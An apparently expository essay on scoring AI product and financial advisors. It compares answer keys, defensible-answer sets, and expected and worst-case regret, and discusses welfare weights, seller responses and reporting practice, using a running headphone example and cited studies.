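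A broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation and have a reasonable basis for thinking that it could be in the best interest of at least some customers. If the same rule covered headphones, recommending C would fail this part, since B dominates it. The broker must also have a reasonable basis for thinking that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest, given facts such as the customer's age, finances, goals and risk tolerance, and must not put their own interest ahead of the customer's. An advisor that recommended B without trying to find out what the user cared about could fail this part even if B was the right pair. Finally, a series of recommendations must not be excessive when taken together. An advisor that suggested new headphones every three months might fail this part even if each pair was good.

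The Commission judges a broker's recommendation by the situation when it was made, not by how the investment turned out. This suits cases like the hiker's insurance, where hindsight would be unfair. Brokers must consider the reasonable alternatives and their costs, but they don't have to find the single best or cheapest product, so A and B could both pass for the same user even if one is $45 better.

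For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar trained auditors to pose as clients and show financial advisers different portfolios. Some portfolios chased recent high returns, some held a lot of one employer's stock, and others held index funds, which spread money across a whole market for a low fee. Advisers often encouraged the clients who were chasing returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

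The researchers judged whether the adviser moved each client toward or away from a recognized mistake, so they did not need to know the client's perfect portfolio. They used different portfolios to see whether the direction depended on what paid the adviser. This method works only where experts agree on what counts as a mistake. Experts widely agree that high fees and poor diversification usually harm investors, although a nervous client might gain something from an adviser who keeps them from selling in a panic. For headphones, the evaluator would need an equally clear mistake, such as buying C when B is available.

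### What good conduct leaves out

An evaluator could score an AI advisor on whether it asked about the user's needs, compared the options, disclosed any sponsorship and explained its choice. These are all worth checking, but an advisor can do each of them without improving the recommendation.

As the table of repeats shows, most of the chatbot responses that recommended products in the audit also asked the user something, so counting questions would barely separate good advisors from bad ones. The evaluator has to check whether the user's answer could have changed the recommendation. Checking the questions is still worthwhile because it exposed one-sided questions in Li's test when the final answers looked fine.

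An advisor can disclose only what it knows. Advertising is still rare in the tools that AI agents use, and Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of it on only 579 of 101,363 open servers that offer such tools. But of the 6,499 ads that the tools returned, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% had none of the disclosures the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. An advisor that passes on one of these products can't tell the user that someone paid to promote it. *AI Agents are not ready* raises a related objection to applying the legal duties of human agents to AI: trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it is unclear who is responsible. This matters more to a court than to an evaluator, who can score what the user received without deciding who is liable.

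Disclosure also may not change what people do. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbots' persuasive effect.

Explanations are easy to produce for almost any choice. Allouah and colleagues told their agents to give their criteria, say how each product performed on them and state any assumptions about the user. Those instructions covered everything a conduct standard would require of an explanation, yet moving a product up one row could more than double its chance of selection. An evaluator who read only one of these explanations could not tell that the product's position had mattered.

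A paired test can catch that, but not an advisor that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose an advisor asks every headphone user about budget and comfort, compares all three pairs, discloses that C is sponsored and explains accurately why B sounds better than A. It always recommends B, whichever pair is sponsored and whatever order the pairs are listed in. Half of the users would pay only $20 a point, and each of them ends up $30 worse off than with A.

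## How should advice be scored when the best option is uncertain?

An advisor that always recommends headphones B suits users who would pay $70 for each extra point of quality, but leaves those who would pay only $20 worse off by $30 each. It could get full marks, half marks or a mean regret of $15, depending on how the evaluator scores its recommendations.

To compare scoring rules, suppose the two kinds of user are equally common and four advisors serve them. One always recommends A, one always B and one always C. The fourth first asks each user a question, which puts the user to $2 worth of trouble. The user answers accurately, and the advisor then recommends A to the $20 users and B to the $70 users.

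### Four scoring rules

Write *r*(*a*, *u*) for the regret of user *u* when the advisor recommends *a*. The simplest rule compares the recommendation with a single correct answer, *k*:

match = 1 if *a* = *k*, and 0 otherwise

The evaluator only has to choose *k*. Here that would be B, which has the lowest average regret of the three pairs.

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between A and B can accept any answer in a set *D* of defensible ones:

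membership = 1 if *a* is in *D*, and 0 otherwise

This requires a reason to exclude each option outside *D*, but not a ranking of the options inside it. *D* could contain every option that is best for some plausible user, which here means A and B. When a user's own choices conflict, *D* could consist of the options that Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves unbeaten.

Expected regret averages the losses over the people who ask. If *P*(*u*) is the share of users of type *u*, and *a*ᵤ is what the advisor recommends to them, then

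expected regret = sum over types *u* of *P*(*u*) × *r*(*a*ᵤ, *u*)

plus the cost of any questions. The evaluator needs to know how common each type is and how much each option is worth to it, in a unit such as dollars.

Worst-case regret drops the shares and takes the largest loss:

worst-case regret = max over possible types *u* of *r*(*a*ᵤ, *u*)

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes this as letting an adversary choose the user's utility function from all those still possible. Li's check on recommendations worked the same way. The evaluator needs to know what users might want, but not how likely each possibility is.

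| Advisor | Matches B | In the set {A, B} | Mean regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 100% | $22.50 | $45 |
| Always B | 100% | 100% | $15 | $30 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | $47.50 | $50 |
| Asks, then recommends | 50% | 100% | $2 | $2 |

The advisor that asks is clearly the best for its users, but it gets only half marks when scored on how often it recommends B, because the answer key counts its correct recommendations of A as errors. Under the same scoring, an advisor that always recommends A and one that always recommends C both get zero, although C costs users more than twice as much on average.

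Scoring by set membership avoids both mistakes, but it can't distinguish between the other three advisors. The evaluator can improve it by shrinking the set during the conversation. For example, once a user says they wouldn't pay $60 for better sound, B is no longer a defensible answer.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies ways of measuring how well AI judges agree with people. It proves a general result that two measures can be relied on to rank systems in the same order only if one is an increasing function of the other. Match and regret fail this condition, because two wrong answers get the same match score however different their regrets are.

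Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, gives a simple example with three options worth 100, 99 and 0. One buyer picks the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise, for a mean regret of 10. Another picks the best option only 80% of the time but otherwise picks the one worth 99, for a mean regret of 0.2. The less accurate buyer does much better, because

mean regret = error rate × average regret per error

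and accuracy measures only the error rate.

### Two scores for the same stock advice

Rankings can conflict like this in real tests too. In *Conv-FinRe*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had ten people each make 23 investment choices among ten stocks, then asked AI models to rank the stocks for each person at each step. They scored the rankings in several ways, including how often the person's actual choice came first and how well the order matched an estimate of the stocks' utility to that person.

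| Model | Utility score (maximum 1) | Ranked the person's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| XuanYuan3 70B, trained on financial text | 0.92 | 54% |
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% |

Llama gave better advice than XuanYuan3 if the utilities are right, but worse advice if the choices are right. The 0.05 gap in utility is larger than it looks because a random order already scores 0.73. Llama achieved 89% of the possible improvement over a random order, and XuanYuan3 achieved 70%.

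A utility-based score is better than a match score only if the utilities are reasonable, and the ones Wang and colleagues used are doubtful. They defined a stock's utility as its average return over the past week, minus penalties for volatility and for its largest fall, and estimated the size of the penalties from each person's choices. Last week's return is a poor guide to what a stock will do next. Llama's rankings correlated about as strongly with recent returns alone (0.73) as with the full utility (0.74), so its high score may mostly reflect a preference for stocks that had just gone up. The auditors who tested human financial advisers treated chasing returns as a mistake.

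### How much depends on who is asking?

The mean regrets in the headphone table are for equal numbers of $20 and $70 users. If *p* is the share of $20 users, the mean regret is $45 × (1 − *p*) for always recommending A and $30 × *p* for always recommending B.

| Share of $20 users | Always A | Always B | Always C | Asks, then recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $36 | $6 | $46 | $2 |
| 50% | $22.50 | $15 | $47.50 | $2 |
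| 60% | $18 | $18 | $48 | $2 |
| 80% | $9 | $24 | $49 | $2 |

Always C scores worst in every row, and the advisor that asks scores best for any share between about 7% and 95%. An evaluator can report both findings without knowing much about the users. Whether always A beats always B depends on whether the share is above 60%, so the evaluator shouldn't report a winner between those two without good evidence about the share.

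A single answer key doesn't show how close that comparison is. When 59% of users are $20 users, B has the lower average regret and becomes the key, so an advisor that always recommends B scores 100% and one that always recommends A scores 0%. At 61%, the scores swap, even though the two advisors' average regrets are within a dollar of each other in both cases.

The ranking also depends on the dollar figures. With equal shares, always B is better than always A only if the second group would pay more than $60 a point. At $50 a point, B's advantage for that group is only $15, and always A has the lower mean regret ($7.50 against $15).

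The assumption that users answer accurately is less important, because the advisor that asks does better than one that always recommends B unless more than about a third of the answers are wrong.

### What the worst case leaves out

Worst-case regret avoids any argument about shares. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains that recommending the option with the smallest maximum regret limits how much any user can lose, provided that the user's true preferences are among those considered.

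However, the result depends on the most extreme users the evaluator is willing to consider. When users would pay between $20 and $70 a point, B's worst-case regret is $30 and A's is $45. If the evaluator includes even one user who would pay only $5, B's worst-case regret rises to $52.50, so A becomes the safer recommendation. For the headphones, A has the lower worst-case regret whenever the lowest and highest amounts users would pay per point add up to less than $80.

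Worst-case regret also counts a rare mistake as much as a common one. If one $70 user in a thousand accidentally answers no, that user gets A and loses $45 plus the $2 for answering. The advisor that asks then has a worst-case regret of $47, which ranks it behind always B, although its mean regret is still about $2. This rule would make sense if the rare mistake could bankrupt or injure someone, but it is too strict for headphones.

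Minimizing worst-case regret is different from maximizing worst-case utility, which *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) treats as an alternative goal. A user who values each point of the quality score at $20 comes out $50 ahead with A and $20 ahead with B. Users who value each point at $70 gain hundreds of dollars from either pair, so the lowest utility always belongs to a $20 user, and maximizing it means choosing A however much the $70 users lose. Regret compares each user's outcome with the best that user could have had, so it still counts the losses of people who would gain a lot from any headphones.

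Low regret in one test also doesn't show that an advisor understands the user. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. For example, the fact that a user would pay more than $40 a point is enough for an advisor to recommend B from the three pairs with no regret. If a shop adds a pair for $195 with a score of 9, which costs $90 for each point above B, that fact isn't enough to choose between B and the new pair.

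### Averaging over people

Always recommending B costs half of the users $30 and the rest nothing, an average of $15. An advisor that costs every user $15 has the same mean, and so does one that costs one user in twenty $300. Most people would consider the last one the worst, especially if the same kind of user loses every time, such as people with hearing aids. An evaluator should therefore report the mean loss, how many users lose more than a stated amount, and who those users are.

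Adding up dollars can also favor wealthier users, as it did when the two groups of headphone users differed only in income. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) shows that a dollar should count for less when it goes to people who would pay more, if those people tend to be richer.

An evaluator can handle this with welfare weights, which *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) interprets as the rate at which a planner would trade money for one group against money for another. Such weights can reverse a ranking based on the number of people helped. In an example from *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), one policy moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 on a scale, and another moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. With the study's median weights of 100 for a step at the bottom and 50 for a step near the top, the first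 policy is worth 100,000 and the second 75,000.

For the headphones, recommending A to everyone scores the same as recommending B to everyone if a dollar counts 1.5 times as much for the $20 users as for the $70 users, since $30 × 1.5 = $45. How much richer the $70 users must be to justify that weight depends on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people have more to spend. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that a pound matters half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and cites estimates in which its value falls faster. On the Treasury's assumption, A is the better single recommendation if the $70 users have over 50% more to spend. On the cited estimate with the fastest fall, about 31% more is enough.

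The Treasury uses this figure to compare people living at different times, and an evaluator doesn't have to adopt it for shoppers. But adding up unweighted dollars is also a choice, because it counts every shopper's dollar equally, and an evaluator who does that should say so. The problem doesn't arise when scoring advice to one user, because that user's dollars are all worth the same to them.

### When sellers respond to the advisor

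All the scores so far assume that products and prices don't depend on the advisor. If many people use the same advisor, sellers will have a reason to set prices and write product descriptions with it in mind. The advisor that does best at today's prices might then not be the best for shoppers once sellers have adapted.

Ning tested this in an invented market with two subscription sellers. Each contract combined a monthly charge, usage fees, a free allowance and credits. A seller could add a markup of 0, 4 or 8 a month and could describe its fees plainly, in a jumbled order, or in units the buyer had to convert. The description never changed what the buyer would pay. The buyer was a small AI model, Qwen3-8B, which was told how much each service was worth and could also buy nothing.

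In the version of the buyer with a calculator, the model turned each contract into a sum, and ordinary software worked out the totals and picked the better offer. In the disclosure version, the model received the correct total for each contract and chose the offer itself. The test ran both versions on every combination of prices and descriptions in 48 scenarios.

| | Calculator | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
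| Picked the best option | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| Mean regret at fixed offers | 8.22 | 13.23 |
| Consumer surplus once sellers respond (lower bound) | 32.92 | 53.06 |

At fixed offers, the calculator is better on both accuracy and mean regret, even though each of its errors costs more (about 51 in the simulation's currency, compared with 42).

For the last row, Ning looked for patterns of seller behavior in which neither seller could gain by changing its behavior alone, and used the one that was worst for consumers. This reversed the order, as sellers charged a markup of 4 when facing the calculator and none when facing disclosure. The calculator's remaining errors seem to have occurred where sellers could profit from them. When the rival charged a markup of 4 and jumbled its fees, a seller with the same markup earned 28.23 by jumbling its own fees and 17.73 by stating them plainly.

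The result shows that such a reversal is possible, but it is weak evidence that real markets would behave this way. When Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the game again, the advantage of disclosure ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so even its direction is uncertain. The game also limited sellers to three markups and provided the correct totals for free.

An evaluator who wants to know whether one user got good advice can ignore the effect of advice on prices, because one person's purchase doesn't change them. In 16 scenarios set aside for checking, when sellers behaved as they would toward calculator users, a buyer with the calculator did better than one with disclosure (26.51 against 21.03). When sellers behaved as they would toward disclosure users, the buyer with disclosure did better (52.02 against 49.83). Nearly all the benefit of disclosure came from lower markups, which a single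 shopper can't bring about.

Market effects matter when a shop is choosing an assistant for all its customers, or when a regulator is deciding whether to require sellers to state a total price. Even then, the evaluator may not need a full model of the market. As a simpler check, the evaluator can raise one seller's price or complicate its fees and see whether the advisor still recommends that seller. If it does, sellers have a reason to raise their prices or complicate their fees.

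Better rankings can also leave some people worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which every consumer has an assistant that correctly identifies the two best products for them. The consumer then chooses between the two, but gives too much weight to either price or quality, whichever stands out. Someone who used to choose a premium product over a poor one may now see it next to a mid-range one, focus on the price difference, and switch, even though the lost quality was worth more to them than the savings. This can happen even when the premium product has become cheaper and consumers as a whole are better off.

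When an advisor offers several products, the evaluator should score the user's final choice as well as the shortlist. A test that scored only the shortlist would give full marks for including the best product, even if the user chose a different one. In Saracay and colleagues' clothing cases, GPT-5.2 included the target item among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the simulated users picked it only 56% of the time.

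### What a test should publish

Readers can't interpret a mean regret of $15 without knowing the preferences behind it. A test report should list the options and their prices, what each option was assumed to be worth to each kind of user, how common each kind was, and where these figures came from. It also helps to include the scores of trivial advisors, such as one that picks at random or one that always recommends the cheapest product. In the stock test, for example, a utility score of 0.92 would look nearly perfect to a reader who didn't know that random picks score 0.73.

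The evaluator should then show how the results change under other reasonable assumptions. Often the clearest way is to give the point at which a conclusion flips, such as a 60% share of $20 users. When the preferences come from an AI judge, the evaluator can repeat the scoring with a different judge. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) did this for a benchmark in which GPT-6 Luna judged what students fitting a range of profiles would prefer. Under the second judge, the same method came first in all three groups of students, with 20% to 25% less excess regret than the next best.

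The paper also measured how much the judges' disagreements mattered. As measured by the second judge, choices based on the first judge's utilities removed 73% to 85% of the excess regret of random choices, while choices based on the second judge's own utilities removed 83% to 87%. This comparison is more useful than an agreement rate alone, because judges can disagree often about options that are almost equally good. But both judges could share a mistake about what students want.

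Most tests will have cases that the evaluator can't score, such as a choice between A and B when nobody knows what the user would pay. Suppose an evaluator can score 40 of 100 cases and finds four errors. The error rate is 10% among the scored cases, but it could be from 4% to 64% overall. The evaluator should publish both the 10% and the range, and should decide which cases to leave out before seeing the advisor's replies.

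Dropping failed replies can make an advisor look much better than it is. Ning's calculator buyer produced an unusable sum in 13.82% of its decisions. Ning counted each as a decision to buy nothing, which was sometimes the best choice. Excluding these decisions would have raised the buyer's accuracy from 84.00% to 93.34%.

A refusal to recommend anything also needs a score. Uğurel and Yabe use the utility of whatever the user then does alone. This rewards an advisor for refusing when its recommendation would have been worse than the user's own choice, but not for refusing all the time. In their simulated city, a loose limit on expected regret raised average utility the most. Tighter limits helped less because travelers had to rely on their own choices more often.

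If people wrote the labels, the test should report how often they agreed. In the student benchmark, two authors agreed on only 69.6% of the comparisons they both labeled, which suggests that the answer for any single student is much less certain than the ranking of the methods. One label per case is seldom enough. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one person's rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items, and collecting three ratings per item helped more than any other change they tried.

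Labels also depend on the question labelers are asked. Two people who both consider A and B reasonable may give different answers if they have to pick one, even though they agree. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting each person mark every answer they consider reasonable. The evaluator can then treat an answer as defensible if at least a stated share of labelers accepted it.

Finally, the evaluator should publish each recommendation with the user's request and the options available, not just the totals. Someone who thinks most headphone buyers would pay $20 a point, or that losses to poorer users should count for more, can then recalculate the scores without rerunning the test.
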